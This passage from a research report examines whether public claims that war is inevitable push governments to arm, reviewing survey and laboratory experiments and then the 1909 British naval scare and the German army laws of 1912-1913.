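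The text said that the risk of conflict with China was higher than at any time since the end of the Cold War, and that China was building a world-class military, stealing information and subsidising its firms. The control group read nothing. Those who read the warning were more supportive of assertive policies, including higher military spending, less trade with China and limits on scientific exchange. The estimated effect was positive for both parties, for all three supposed sources and for all four policies, though some of these 24 estimates were too small to be statistically significant on their own.

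This is the best evidence here that a warning about conflict can make citizens more willing to arm. But the warning came in the same text as specific claims about Chinese behaviour, so the result fits the threat and prophecy accounts equally well. Respondents might have wanted more military spending after reading only about China's military.

Readers of the warning were also not significantly more likely to agree that China threatened the United States. The text may have reminded them of a familiar danger as they chose policies. Or they may have guessed which answers the researchers expected, especially since they, unlike the control group, had to write down their thoughts about the report.

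The researchers think the two parties reacted alike because they had come to agree about China by 2023. Lin and Ralston (2026), in *The Elusive Consensus*, question whether the parties do agree. Americans' favourable views of China also rose by 19 points between 2023 and 2026, although 61 percent still held an unfavourable view, according to Gallup figures cited by Responsible Statecraft, an online magazine that favours a restrained foreign policy. A warning might have less effect now because people are less worried, or more effect because fewer of them have already made up their minds.

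In survey experiments in June 2022 and June 2023, Aksoy, Enamorado and Yang, in *Russian Invasion of Ukraine and Chinese Public Support for War*, linked the invasion to a modest but statistically significant increase in Chinese support for using military force in general. However, they studied the effect of a war and the Western response to it, not the effect of an American official saying that war was coming.

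### Beliefs about whether conflicts can change

Few Americans seem to believe that war with China is certain. In a survey by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, 11 percent of the public called a major military conflict inevitable, 26 percent called it likely and 60 percent thought it possible but not likely. Among "thought leaders", only 1 percent chose "inevitable", according to CSIS's *Americans think conflict with China is possible but unlikely*. So claims of inevitability could still change many people's minds, though the low numbers may also mean that people have heard such claims and rejected them.

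Psychologists have tested the effect of such fatalism in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. In *Promoting the Middle East Peace Process by Changing Beliefs About Group Malleability*, Eran Halperin and colleagues (2011) first surveyed 500 Israeli Jews. Those who thought that groups can change had more positive attitudes towards Palestinians, and these attitudes went with more willingness to compromise. The researchers then ran three experiments, with Israeli Jews, Palestinian citizens of Israel and Palestinians in the West Bank. Some participants read that violent groups can change their nature, and others read that they can't. Those who read that groups can change became more positive towards the other side in their own conflict and more willing to compromise, even though the texts didn't mention that side.

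In *Hope in the Middle East* (2014), Smadar Cohen-Chen and colleagues tested beliefs about conflicts rather than groups, which is closer to this report's question. Israeli Jews who read that conflicts can change felt more hopeful about their own conflict and were more supportive of concessions than those who read that conflicts stay the same.

These are the only experiments described here that varied something like inevitability without changing the facts about the rival. They suggest that fatalism matters even when people learn nothing new about the enemy's strength. But each of Halperin's three experiments had fewer than 80 participants. Both sets of experiments also compared a hopeful message with a hopeless one, so they can't show whether hopelessness made people less willing to compromise or hope made them more willing. Finally, they measured support for concessions rather than for weapons,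 and someone who has given up on a peace deal might still oppose buying more weapons.

### Games in which players can strike first

In laboratory games, participants make choices with money at stake instead of stating opinions. Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi (2013), in *Preemptive Strike*, paired players at computers and let each attack the other. An attack cost the attacker a little money and the victim much more, and it left the victim unable to strike back. If nobody attacked, both players kept all their money, so the only benefit of attacking was protection from the other player.

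Many players attacked anyway. They did so much more often when the other player could also attack, which suggests that they acted from fear rather than spite. Being vulnerable was enough to create a small-scale security dilemma, without any public claim that conflict was inevitable. Players might have attacked even more often if they had heard such a claim, but the game didn't test this.

In *Perspective-Taking and Security Dilemma Thinking*, Kertzer, Brutger and Quek (2024) used parallel survey experiments in China and the United States to test whether people fear a rival less after considering how their own side looks to it. They found signs of the security dilemma in both publics, which tended to see the other country's military actions as threatening and to miss how threatening their own country's actions looked. Taking the rival's perspective helped less than many scholars had assumed,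 and it could backfire when people came to see the rival's aims as a danger to their own country. So people who stop believing that war is inevitable won't necessarily trust the rival more.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned people to read a statement that war is inevitable and then measured their support for arming. Of the closest studies, *War and Peace*, a survey registered for January 2025, gave people optimistic and pessimistic forecasts for the world economy and asked how likely a conflict between the United States and China was under each. Expected conflict was therefore the outcome, not the treatment. *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, an informal pilot, asked 42 members of an online group to estimate the chances of cooperation between the two countries. About half of them first imagined being a president who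 learns that China has a rapidly self-improving AI. Imagining this may have raised their estimates, but the sample was tiny and the pilot asked for forecasts, not preferences about arming.

A better survey would give everyone the same accurate facts about a rival's forces. One group would read no expert statement. A second would read an expert's statement that war with the rival cannot be avoided, a third would read the same expert saying that war is likely but avoidable, and a fourth would read the expert saying that the rival is racing and must not win. Half of each group would also get more alarming facts about the rival. Researchers could then compare the effect of the expert's statements with the effect of the more alarming facts. None of the studies so far allows this comparison.

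The survey should ask respondents how much extra tax they would pay for weapons, whether they would support a treaty that limited both sides, and how likely they think the rival is to arm. The last question matters because the models predict that a claim has the most effect on people whose estimate is close to the threshold at which they stop preferring restraint. The researchers would need about 1,800 people in each group, more than three times as many as in 2018, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of a tenth of a point on Zhang and Dafoe's scale. A parallel sample in the rival country could read a news report of the expert's statement, which would show whether words that alarm one public also alarm the other.

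A laboratory version could test whether public claims coordinate expectations. Pairs of players would play the stag hunt for money after receiving a message from a third person who earns more if they arm. In some pairs, both players would see the message and know that the other had seen it. In other pairs, only one would see it. If claims work mainly by changing what each side expects of the other, the shared message should lead to much more arming than the private one. If both increase arming equally, the message is probably persuading players directly. If neither has any effect, the players are treating the message as uninformative.

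### From opinions to budgets

Even if such an experiment clearly changed citizens' answers, several more things would have to happen before the change led to more weapons. The effect would have to last longer than the few minutes between reading a text and answering questions, and survive opposing arguments from other speakers. Legislators would have to notice the change in opinion and care about it. Most survey respondents also never face the cost of the weapons they support. Jungherr and colleagues say they don't observe how governments, armed forces or companies turn public attitudes into policy.

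Expert opinion doesn't automatically become policy either. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of more than 100 national security practitioners, conducted for the Institute for Security and Technology with support from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI. Most respondents thought the risk of an AI catastrophe was at or above the level they personally found acceptable, and they leaned towards caution over speed. But a retired Air Force general and the institute's chief executive complain in the foreword that this judgment has not been enough to make institutions act.

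Public opinion may matter most when a government needs a legislature's approval for a large and visible expense, such as a fleet of battleships. It may matter much less when officials can pay for software out of money they already have. An experiment can show whether a claim increases public support for arming, but finding out whether ministers needed that support requires reading what they wrote when they asked for the money.

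## The Anglo-German naval race, 1898 to 1914

Historians can read many of the private papers from the naval race between Britain and Germany, including cabinet letters, naval attachés' reports and the correspondence of Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the German programme. The race is therefore a good case for testing whether public claims led governments to build ships. The main episode is the British naval scare of 1909. Newspapers and opposition politicians demanded eight new battleships, and the government ordered all eight, although it had promised to economise.

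### Tirpitz's plan

Tirpitz took charge of the Imperial Navy Office in 1897. According to Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, he called Britain Germany's "most dangerous enemy" and wanted a fleet as a "political power factor" against it. In March 1898 the German parliament passed his first Navy Law, which called for a fleet of 19 battleships. A second law in 1900 doubled the planned fleet to 38.

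*Strategy and Arms Races* (Echevarria, 2015) describes risk theory, the historians' term for the reasoning behind Germany's naval laws. Tirpitz wanted two German capital ships (the largest warships) for every three British ones. Many naval strategists of the time thought a fleet two-thirds the size of its opponent's had an even chance of winning (Sondhaus, *Britain and the German Naval Threat, 1908-1910*). Britain could then fight Germany only by putting its overseas interests at risk, so Tirpitz expected the British to share power instead, perhaps by giving Germany access to bases and markets.

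Tirpitz wrongly assumed that German industry could keep up with British shipyards, that Britain would not ally with another naval power, and that the German army would not need the money spent on the navy. Britain allied with Japan in 1902 and reached agreements with France in 1904 and Russia in 1907, which let it concentrate on Germany.

The plan also gave Tirpitz a reason to avoid talking about war. Until his fleet reached two-thirds of Britain's strength, the British could destroy it, so he asked for ships in stages and stayed vague about his final goal. His programme began with a private judgment that Britain was the enemy, years before the British naval scares, so British claims about a German threat cannot have caused it. He was also not acting on a belief that war was certain, since he intended the fleet to win concessions without one.

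### Ships ordered on each side

In December 1906 Britain completed HMS *Dreadnought*, which had ten 12-inch guns where earlier battleships had four. The design made every older battleship obsolete, including Britain's own, so Germany could compete from a much more equal starting point.

The Reichstag amended the Navy Law three times. The 1906 amendment added six large cruisers. The 1908 amendment lowered the replacement age for battleships from 25 years to 20. It also set a rate of four new capital ships a year until 1911 and two a year from 1912 to 1917. The 1912 amendment raised the planned fleet to 41 battleships, according to History of War's *German Battleship Classes of the First World War*.

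The table shows the number of dreadnought battleships and battlecruisers (faster ships with similar guns) by budget year. The numbers come from Sondhaus's list of individual ships.

| Budget year | Britain | Germany | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1905–06 | 4 | 0 | Britain begins HMS *Dreadnought* |
| 1906–07 | 3 | 2 | New Liberal government cuts the British programme; first German amendment |
| 1907–08 | 3 | 3 | |
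| 1908–09 | 2 | 4 | Second German amendment takes effect |
| 1909–10 | 10 | 4 | Naval scare; Australia and New Zealand pay for two of the ten |
| 1910–11 | 5 | 4 | |
| 1911–12 | 5 | 4 | Haldane mission to Berlin |
| 1912–13 | 5 | 2 | Third German amendment |
| 1913–14 | 5 | 3 | Navies reach an informal understanding |
| Total | 42 | 26 | |

For three years Britain ordered fewer ships while Germany ordered more. The Liberals wanted the money for social programmes and hoped that Germany would follow their example. Dirk Bönker's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (1914-1918-online, 2015) adds that until well after 1906 British naval planners worried more about France and Russia. Britain was thus slow to react even to actual ships, although Germany's first two Navy Laws were public throughout this time.

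### Three press campaigns

British writers had been imagining a German attack for years before 1909. In Erskine Childers's novel *The Riddle of the Sands* (1903), two yachtsmen discover a German invasion plan. The *Daily Mail* serialised William Le Queux's *The Invasion of 1910* in 1906. Both books appeared after the first two Navy Laws.

In February 1908 the Conservative press called for seven new capital ships a year, and the government ordered two. In the winter of 1908–09 the demand rose to eight, and the government ordered all eight. The third campaign came in December 1909, before a general election. The *Daily Mail* published articles by Robert Blatchford, a former socialist, who wrote that Germany was "deliberately preparing to destroy the British Empire". That month a retired naval officer, Carlyon Bellairs, told an audience that Germany would not borrow money for warships unless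 it "meant business within three or four years", according to a news report in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive.

Blatchford and Bellairs came closest to saying that war was bound to come, but their claims had the least effect. Sondhaus finds that Blatchford's articles failed to start a new scare. The opposition Unionists gained about 20 percentage points in Portsmouth, a naval port, but results in the five other main shipbuilding centres were close to the national average. By then the Commons had authorised all eight ships.

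These campaigns provide a rough version of the test that compares similar cases. The rival was the same and the newspapers were loud each time, but only the campaign that coincided with secret reports that Germany was building ships ahead of schedule preceded a large order. A change of prime minister complicates the comparison. In April 1908, between the first two campaigns, Herbert Asquith, who belonged to the party's "big navy" wing, replaced a prime minister who wanted to spend less on the navy.

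According to Echevarria, the yearbook *Jane's Fighting Ships* ranked the American navy second in the world in 1906 and the German navy only fifth, yet the German fleet was the one that alarmed the British. Fleet size alone clearly didn't cause the alarm. But Tirpitz had designed his fleet for the North Sea, so the British had reasons to fear it even without the novels and newspapers.

### The 1909 scare

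German law set when work on each ship would start, so British officials could normally predict the size of the German fleet several years ahead. In the autumn of 1908 they learned that the German navy had promised the contracts for two ships about six months early. They reasoned that if work started early, the ships might also be ready sooner.

Seligmann's *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare* traces these reports. A Berlin newspaper announced the early orders on 13 October, and Captain Herbert Heath, the British naval attaché, soon confirmed them. In February 1909 Trevor Dawson, a director of the arms company Vickers and former naval officer, went to Danzig to check. When the shipyard there refused to let him in, he walked out onto the ice in front of it and saw work under way on a battleship that was not due to be started until April. He also reported that Krupp, Germany's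 main maker of heavy guns, was buying 1,020 tons of nickel for the second half of 1909, about as much as all the main British arms firms used in a year.

British officials had expected Germany to have 13 dreadnoughts and battlecruisers by the spring of 1912. They now thought it could have 17, or even 21 if its shipyards worked at full capacity. Britain already had 12 finished or under construction. The next table shows the result of each proposed programme if every British ship had been ready in time.

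| New British ships | British total, spring 1912 | Compared with the forecast of 17 | Compared with the 9 Germany actually had |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 1 behind | 7 ahead |
| 6 | 18 | 1 ahead | 9 ahead |
| 8 | 20 | 3 ahead | 11 ahead |

In December 1908 Reginald McKenna, the minister in charge of the navy, asked for six new ships, and the Admiralty later raised this to eight. David Lloyd George and Winston Churchill, also in the cabinet, wanted no more than four. On 24 February 1909 the cabinet agreed to build four immediately and four more if German shipbuilding made them necessary.

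The debate became fully public in March. Asquith told the Commons that Germany might have 17 ships, and Arthur Balfour, the Unionist leader, said 21. George Wyndham, a Conservative MP, supplied the slogan "We want eight, and we won't wait!" *Navy Challenged*, a news report in Papers Past, describes members of the Labour party and of a parliamentary group for arms reduction as "shaken" in their plans to vote against the estimates, and attributes the alarm to Asquith's and Balfour's speeches. Labour MPs and 36 Liberals still opposed the estimates and lost by 322 votes to 83.

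Asquith and McKenna argued that Britain had to keep its lead in the naval race, not that war was inevitable. Many people who wanted eight ships surely expected a war, but someone who thought a strong navy would keep the peace had just as much reason to want them.

### What Germany actually had

Sondhaus lists nine German dreadnoughts and battlecruisers completed by the end of March 1912, the moment of supposed danger, or ten with the *Blücher*, a hybrid that only the British counted as a battlecruiser. Britain had completed 15. It had this lead of six ships without the four conditional ships, the first of which entered service in April.

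The reports that Germany had ordered ships early were true. At the end of March 1909 Tirpitz admitted that the navy had promised two contracts in advance, and said he had done this to get a better price. Sondhaus finds that the builders started only one of these ships, the *Oldenburg*, ahead of schedule, and only a month early. Neither ship entered service early. Britain had also started a ship early, the *Collingwood*, two months before its budget year began.

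Seligmann explains that the Admiralty had good information about German shipyards but much less about what slowed them down. Officials thought that Germany could finish a battleship in 30 to 36 months, or even less. It actually took 36 to 40 months, because the navy kept changing designs and a near-monopoly supplier delivered armour plate late. British officials had seen the larger workshops and assumed that ships would be built faster. McKenna told Parliament that the Admiralty already knew in the winter of 1907–08 that Krupp was expanding, but had seen no sign then that Germany meant to build early (Hansard, 1909).

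By March 1910 the government also had official German completion dates. Hansard gives 8 April 1912 for both ships with early contracts, just after the period that had worried the Admiralty. Britain still began building its four conditional ships a few weeks later, in 1910. Ministers said they couldn't vouch for the German dates, which is understandable after Tirpitz's early contracts. But by then the government had asked for the ships, won the vote and placed the first orders, so cancelling them would have been embarrassing even if everyone had believed the dates.

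### How many ships did the agitation add?

The ministers who wanted to save money had accepted four ships from the start, so public agitation can account for at most the other four. The number is probably smaller, because the cabinet gave preliminary approval to six ships in December 1908, months before the campaign peaked. If those six would have gone ahead anyway, agitation added two. Australia and New Zealand each offered to pay for a ship during the scare, which raises the upper limit for the whole empire to six, or one in seven of the 42 ships in the first table.

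Even the final four ships had other causes. According to Hansard, McKenna gave two main reasons when he confirmed them in July 1909. Italy and Austria-Hungary had each announced four large battleships, and Britain had begun only eight large ships over three years, compared with Germany's eleven. (Sondhaus's list also gives eleven if one includes the *Blücher* and the *Oldenburg*.) McKenna said that these figures did not give "the faintest ground for alarm" in 1909 but that Britain could not safely continue at the same rate. According to Sondhaus, the July debate was fairly calm.

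Arthur Lee, a Unionist MP, suspected that the four extra ships would only bring forward orders for 1910–11. But the government didn't count them towards that year's programme, and ordered another five. The scare's effect may therefore have lasted beyond the order for those four ships. In April 1909 the Admiralty dropped its rule of matching the next two navies combined and aimed instead for 60 percent more capital ships than Germany. From then on it ordered five ships a year. In Richardson's terms, the new rule made explicit how Britain would respond to each new German ship. But it was also a practical answer to a German law that already provided for four ships a year, so the Admiralty might have adopted it without a scare.

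### Did ministers and admirals believe the danger?

Some historians have treated the scare as a pretext. Nicholas Lambert, quoted by Seligmann, thinks the prewar Admiralty was less worried about Germany than it claimed and exploited public fears to get money. Lloyd George dismissed the reports at the time as "contractors' gossip".

Seligmann has better evidence that the Admiralty was sincere. McKenna had been a Treasury minister who favoured cuts, and Asquith had put him in charge of the navy because he wanted someone sceptical about its spending. McKenna risked his career by threatening to resign over eight ships. Sir Alfred Winsloe, one of the admirals who ran the navy, gave the forecasts of 17 and 21 ships in a private letter to a fellow officer and added that "we cannot afford to hesitate". In 1913 the Admiralty still stated that Germany had conditionally awarded the two contracts in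 the autumn of 1908, and it did so in an internal publication, where it had no need to frighten voters.

The record of decisions therefore favours the threat account, though officials were partly mistaken about the threat. They cited German contracts, shipyards and guns, and the papers Seligmann quotes don't show them giving inevitable war as a reason for building ships. Still, they always put the worst interpretation on what they learned. Seligmann considers whether they were seeing what they already believed about German hostility, but prefers to call them prudent. Years of invasion stories could have made them more ready to suspect the worst, but nobody has produced a document showing this.

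The opposition's behaviour fits the pretext account better. The Unionists wanted more ships, but they also wanted an election. Sondhaus describes how they used the naval issue to divide the Liberals, who now had to pay for both battleships and old-age pensions. Lloyd George responded with the People's Budget, which placed most of the new taxes on the wealthy. Unionists who had called for the ships then opposed the budget, and the House of Lords rejected it in November 1909.

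### Mulliner and the arms makers

Herbert Hall Mulliner ran Coventry Ordnance Works, which had built a large plant for naval guns but had too few orders. In May 1906 he warned the Admiralty that Krupp was expanding its capacity to make heavy guns. *Mulliner & The Big Navy Scare*, a page on Arming All Sides, a campaign website about the arms trade, attributes the whole navy scare to him and calls his claims "entirely false".

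The papers don't support such a large role for Mulliner. He was right that Krupp was expanding, but the Admiralty had known this since 1905. A senior officer wrote on Mulliner's 1906 letter that "a confirmation of this intelligence from an unprejudiced source is desirable". When Mulliner wrote again in 1908, the director of naval intelligence noted that he only confirmed other reports. The cabinet had agreed on four ships plus four a week before Mulliner visited Downing Street on 3 March 1909. The campaign site emphasizes this visit, which came ten days before the government published its larger naval estimates.

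The Admiralty was also consulting gun makers well before then. Hansard records that in November 1908 it asked one firm about increasing output, and that two firms began expanding their works in February 1909. So arms companies knew early that large orders might be coming. Seligmann suggests that the Admiralty trusted Dawson's reports because he was a former officer, but his firm, Vickers, could profit from new battleships just as Coventry could. He was therefore not a disinterested check on the attaché's reports, even if the battleship he saw at Danzig was real.

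Mulliner himself did not benefit much. According to Arming All Sides, the government could not be seen to reward a company whose head had lobbied so openly, and he left with a generous payoff. After a rear admiral replaced him, Coventry began to receive large orders. From August 1909, Mulliner wrote angry letters to *The Times* about his warnings and the Admiralty's treatment of him.

### How each side reacted to the other's words

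German officials mostly discounted the British campaign. In January 1909 Tirpitz suspected that "big navy" circles in London had arranged it, and in March the German ambassador described the argument over whether to build four or eight ships as a matter of party politics. Germany kept ordering four ships a year until 1911, as the 1908 law provided, and did not order more in response to British speeches or even to the eight British ships.

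If anything, the British ships made Tirpitz more cautious. In May 1909 he wrote privately that the navy should "stick it out", and he turned to improving training instead of expanding construction. In January he had been willing to let Britain build four ships for every three German ones, and by November he was offering three for every two. This roughly fits the warning account, in which a rival makes concessions when it sees resolve. But he was responding mainly to the building programme that Parliament was funding, rather than to the British public's fears.

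The extra ships that came from the scare were therefore mainly a British build-up rather than an arms race as defined earlier. Public claims may have helped to produce them, but they did not lead Germany to build extra ships in response.

British officials were equally reluctant to take German words at face value. On 17 March 1909 Tirpitz told a Reichstag committee that Germany would have 13 of the new ships in 1912, and only late in the year. Sondhaus's list shows that it reached 13 that October, excluding the *Prinzregent Luitpold*, whose listed completion date looks too early. Tirpitz was telling the truth, but the British had just learned of the contracts he had kept quiet about. "We must have a large margin against lying!" wrote Sir John Fisher, the head of the Royal Navy. A Foreign Office clerk thought Germany's capabilities were what mattered, whatever the Germans said. Their distrust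 is what one would expect from Aumann's argument about cheap talk.

Hostile words sometimes had more effect than reassuring ones. In October 1908 the *Daily Telegraph* published an interview in which Kaiser Wilhelm II said that most of his subjects were anti-British. The interview heightened British fears and prompted the Navy League, a pressure group, to call for eight ships. This is the clearest sign in these sources that the public reacted to a rival's words. But the Kaiser had not predicted war, and the Navy League did not control the budget.

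1914-1918-online also describes Jan Rüger's argument that launches and fleet reviews became "naval theatre". Crowds watched ships that symbolised the nation and its rivalry with the other power, which sustained public hostility even after Britain had secured its lead. On this view, a battleship launch was both rhetoric and armament, so separating the two is artificial. The argument helps explain why people came to see the two countries as enemies, but much less about why the cabinet chose eight ships over six.

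Historians also disagree about how much of British naval policy was aimed at Germany. Scholars of the German programme, such as Michael Epkenhans, treat Tirpitz's challenge as serious. Many historians of the Royal Navy now give it less weight, and Andreas Rose argues that British officials and journalists exaggerated the German danger. If Rose is right, threat inflation may have played a larger part, but Britain may also have been arming partly to defend its empire against other powers. The eight ships of 1909 are hard to reconcile with the more sceptical view, because ministers argued about them for months in terms of German ship numbers and cited Italy and Austria-Hungary mainly when they confirmed the last four.

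### Why the naval race eased

By the end of 1909 the two navies were close to agreeing on numbers. Tirpitz's three-to-two offer would have allowed Britain 15 ships for every 10 German ones, and the Admiralty's new standard required 16. Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, German chancellor since July, also wanted each country to promise neutrality if a third power attacked the other. Britain thought this would wreck its agreements with France and Russia. The talks failed because the governments wanted different things from them, and less talk of war would not have changed that.

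In February 1912 Richard Haldane, the British war secretary, went to Berlin to try again for a naval agreement while Germany was preparing the third amendment to its navy law. Bönker thinks the mission never had a chance, because Tirpitz could block any agreement he disliked and Britain wanted to keep its superiority at a lower price. Churchill, who by then ran the navy, then proposed a "naval holiday", a year in which neither country would start new ships. According to Arming All Sides, Tirpitz called it "another dishonest British manoeuvre, like the Mulliner scare". If he did, the scare of 1909 had made a later offer of restraint less believable. The damage was probably small, since Bönker regards the talk of naval holidays as propaganda.

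The race eased without a treaty. In March 1913 Churchill told Parliament that the two governments practically agreed on the relative size of their fleets for the next few years. The Spectator summarised this as "an independent coincidence of opinion" and not a bargain. Echevarria considers the race over by mid-1913.

Much of the slowdown was already set in German law, because the 1908 amendment had scheduled a drop in 1912 from four ships a year to two. Tirpitz had secretly planned to fill the gap with another navy bill, but the 1912 amendment filled only part of it. Germany was also short of money. In 1909 the Reichstag had rejected a tax reform meant to help pay for armaments, while Britain had found new revenue through the People's Budget. The German army then began to compete for funds, and production of heavy battleships fell after 1912.

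The naval dispute eased considerably between 1910 and 1913, but not because people had stopped predicting war. That easing is hard to reconcile with Sondhaus's conclusion that Britain's commitment to winning the race, firm by the spring of 1910, "made war with Imperial Germany inevitable". Bönker's view is more convincing. He thinks the race left behind distrust and narrowed the room for diplomacy, but did not cause the decision for war in 1914.

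On the withdrawal test, naval building slowed even as claims of inevitable war became more common in Berlin, including at the Kaiser's War Council of December 1912. This is evidence against those claims having driven the naval race. They may still have affected German arming, because the generals who expected a war wanted soldiers more than battleships, and they got them through the army laws of 1912 and 1913.

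## German army expansion and the belief in inevitable war, 1911 to 1914

Germany's army grew by about 22,000 men between 1900 and 1910, and by about 178,000 in the next four years. *Strength of the German Army*, from German History in Documents and Images, lists 600,516 men in 1900, 622,483 in 1910 and 800,646 in 1914. During those last four years, a growing number of German officers and writers said that a great war was inevitable, and Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the General Staff, agreed. The army laws are therefore a better test of the effect of such claims than the naval race was.

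### From Agadir to the War Council

In July 1911 Germany sent a gunboat to the Moroccan port of Agadir to demand compensation for France's growing control of Morocco. Britain backed France, and in November Germany settled for some territory in central Africa. Many German nationalists saw this as a humiliation. According to German History in Documents and Images, nationalist critics began to complain in 1911 that the government was neglecting the army. They said the country was in mortal danger because the French and Russian armies were growing and Germany might soon be unable to fight both.

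The complaint that the army had been neglected had some basis. The army fell from 1.065 percent of the population in 1900 to 0.959 percent in 1910. Tirpitz's battleships had taken much of the money, and the war ministry had been reluctant to expand the army, partly because it feared having to accept more middle-class officers and recruits from socialist cities.

In January 1912 a retired general, August Keim, founded the Army League to campaign for more soldiers, as the German Navy League had campaigned for more ships. The same year another retired general, Friedrich von Bernhardi, published *Germany and the Next War*. In *The Iron Dice* (2024), a study of fatalism among leaders, the political scientist Dominic Tierney writes that Bernhardi saw a relentless struggle for existence, driven by growing populations and competition for resources. This was Social Darwinism, which applied the survival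 of the fittest to nations. Anyone who accepted it would expect war whatever diplomats in Paris or St Petersburg did.

In early December 1912 the German ambassador in London reported Haldane's warning that Britain would not stand by while Germany defeated France. Kaiser Wilhelm II summoned Moltke and several admirals to a meeting on 8 December that historians call the War Council. According to the diary of Admiral Georg von Müller, who was there, Moltke called war unavoidable and said "the sooner the better". Tirpitz wanted to wait eighteen months so that the navy could prepare. Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg was absent, and Müller thought the meeting had achieved almost nothing.

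Moltke was speaking in private, so his statement was not a public claim that war was inevitable, but it is good evidence that he meant what he said. He also wanted the press to make a war against Russia more popular, so at least some of the public talk may have come from people who had already made up their minds.

### The army laws of 1912 and 1913

The main decisions followed each other quickly.

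| Date | Decision | Size |
|---|---|---|
| March 1911 | Germany passes a five-year army law | About 515,000 soldiers by 1915–16 |
| May 1912 | Germany raises the target | 544,211 soldiers |
| Around 1 March 1913 | The German government proposes a much larger increase | From 790,000 to 890,000 men in 1914, on a wider count |
| 6 March 1913 | The French premier proposes longer military service | Three years instead of two |
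| March 1913 | Russian military leaders present the "Great Programme" | Two more army corps and more artillery |
| June 1914 | The Russian programme receives full approval | |

The German figures come from *World War I Centennial* and *The Arms Race Shifts into High Gear*, both on the popular history site Mental Floss, and they don't form a single series. The lower figures leave out non-commissioned officers and one-year volunteers, while those for 1913 and 1914 include them, along with officers and auxiliary personnel. On a similar basis, the 1912 law added about 29,000 men and the 1913 law added between 100,000 and 120,000, depending on the count. The 1913 law cost 895 million marks up front and another 184 million a year, making it the largest military spending bill in German history.

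France had 519,000 soldiers in peacetime in 1912 and was already conscripting a larger share of its young men than Germany, so it could not easily find more recruits. The obvious alternative was to keep each conscript for a third year. According to a news report of 6 March 1913 in Papers Past, this would enlarge the French army by 60 percent, which looks too high because a third year adds one annual intake to the two already in the barracks. The law passed in August, after demonstrations in March and riots in May by soldiers who had learned they would have to stay another year (Mental Floss).

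Germany enlarged its army in 1912, and its government presented another army bill at the very beginning of March 1913. A history blog, Roads to the Great War (2017), claims that Russia started this cycle with its Great Programme that month and the other powers responded, but the dates don't support this for Germany. Russia did not fully approve the programme until June 1914, so few of the additional soldiers can have been in uniform when war broke out weeks later. German leaders were therefore alarmed mainly by the army Russia would have in a few years' time.

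### What moved each decision

The German government was already working on the 1912 army law in late 1911, before the Army League existed and before Bernhardi's book came out. Neither can have prompted the law, although both may have helped it pass the Reichstag. The Agadir crisis is a better explanation, since it had shown that Germany might have to fight Britain and France together. Bethmann also had a domestic reason to favour the army, because he wanted to limit Tirpitz's new navy bill and tax revenue could not cover what both services asked for.

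In October 1912, before the 1913 army law, Serbia, Bulgaria, Greece and Montenegro began the Balkan Wars by attacking the Ottoman Empire, and they soon conquered most of its European territory. Austria-Hungary, Germany's main ally, now had a larger and more confident Serbia on its southern border. In a general war it would have to keep more troops there and could send fewer against Russia, so Germany would have to make up the difference. David Stevenson's and David Herrmann's histories of the land arms race both treat these wars as central to Germany's decision to expand its army. Preparations for the bill also seem to have begun in November, before the War Council met.

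The difference in size between the two laws supports this explanation. Nationalists were already loud in the spring of 1912, but the government added only 29,000 men. A year later, after a war had changed the balance of forces in south-eastern Europe, it added about four times as many. The comparison is imperfect because the Army League had also had another year to recruit members and lobby politicians.

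Germany's war plan gave the generals a much older reason to want more men. Alfred von Schlieffen, Moltke's predecessor, had planned to send almost the whole army against France before turning on Russia, and his 1905 draft required more divisions than Germany had. But the army barely grew for several years after that, so this long-standing shortage can't explain why the government expanded the army in 1913.

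Moltke was the man in the German government most convinced that war was coming, and this belief probably had its greatest effect on the number of men he requested. Two weeks after the War Council he asked for about 300,000 more, and a chief of staff who expected peace might have been satisfied with fewer. Even so, he argued largely from the number of troops each side could field, as the threat account predicts. The war ministry, still worried about the quality of its officers, agreed to less than half of the increase he wanted.

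The record of how the two laws were decided therefore best supports the explanation that Germany was responding to threats, with rivalry between the army and the navy playing some part. Public claims may have made the bills easier to pass. The Reichstag accepted an enormous expense in 1913, although it had rejected the tax reform of 1909, and the campaign by Keim's Army League could be one reason. But the Balkan Wars could equally have changed the deputies' minds without the campaign.

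The German army laws provoked a response from a rival, unlike the British ships of 1909. French leaders responded within days, and Mental Floss presents the three-year law as the only option Germany had left them. In 1913 France and Russia also agreed to a large railway-building programme in Russian Poland, which would let Russian troops reach the German border sooner. This was a full arms race. But the French government was responding to a proposed German army of 890,000 men, and it would have had the same reason to respond if Bernhardi had published nothing.

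### Mommsen's self-fulfilling prophecy

The German historian Wolfgang Mommsen gave the talk of war a larger role in *The topos of inevitable war in Germany in the decade before 1914* (1981). A topos is a theme that people repeat so often that they stop questioning it. According to Tierney, Mommsen argued that German fatalism was "home-made", the product of two decades of nationalist agitation that official policy had never managed to contain. By the summer of 1914 the leaders believed they could no longer control events. Mommsen concluded that this belief must have helped them overcome their reservations about war, and that it worked as a self-fulfilling prophecy.

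If Mommsen is right, the government was partly a victim of the claims, whereas in the pretext account officials invent or exploit a danger to get money. Conservative politicians had used extreme nationalism to compete with one another and defeat the socialists. Once millions of voters had heard for years that Germany's enemies meant to destroy it, a chancellor who compromised with those enemies looked weak.

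The French historian Pierre Renouvin reached a similar judgment decades earlier. According to 1914-1918-Online, he considered the decisive causes of the war to be the willingness of German and Austro-Hungarian leaders to risk it and the German leaders' belief that it was inevitable. Luigi Albertini, who wrote the most detailed study of the crisis, put the final responsibility on Germany's military planners, whose mobilisation plans turned the crisis into a war. The two explanations overlap, since an officer who expected war had more reason to insist on a plan that left no time for talks.

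Mommsen and Renouvin were explaining the decision to fight, but their argument could also apply to arming if belief in inevitable war affected how German leaders interpreted their rivals' actions. Tierney notes that these leaders feared French and Russian rearmament but ignored how far it was a response to Germany's own. Someone who already believed that France and Russia were preparing to attack would take the French three-year law as proof, while someone who thought war was avoidable might have recognised it as a reply to the German bill and considered offering to limit both armies. In Richardson's terms, belief in inevitable war would then have increased Germany's reaction to each additional French or Russian soldier.

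Claims that war was inevitable could have affected the arms race even if they did not start it. This effect is hard to observe because Germany passed its largest army law before the French and Russian replies took effect, and the war began before Germany could pass another.

### Tierney's study of fatalism

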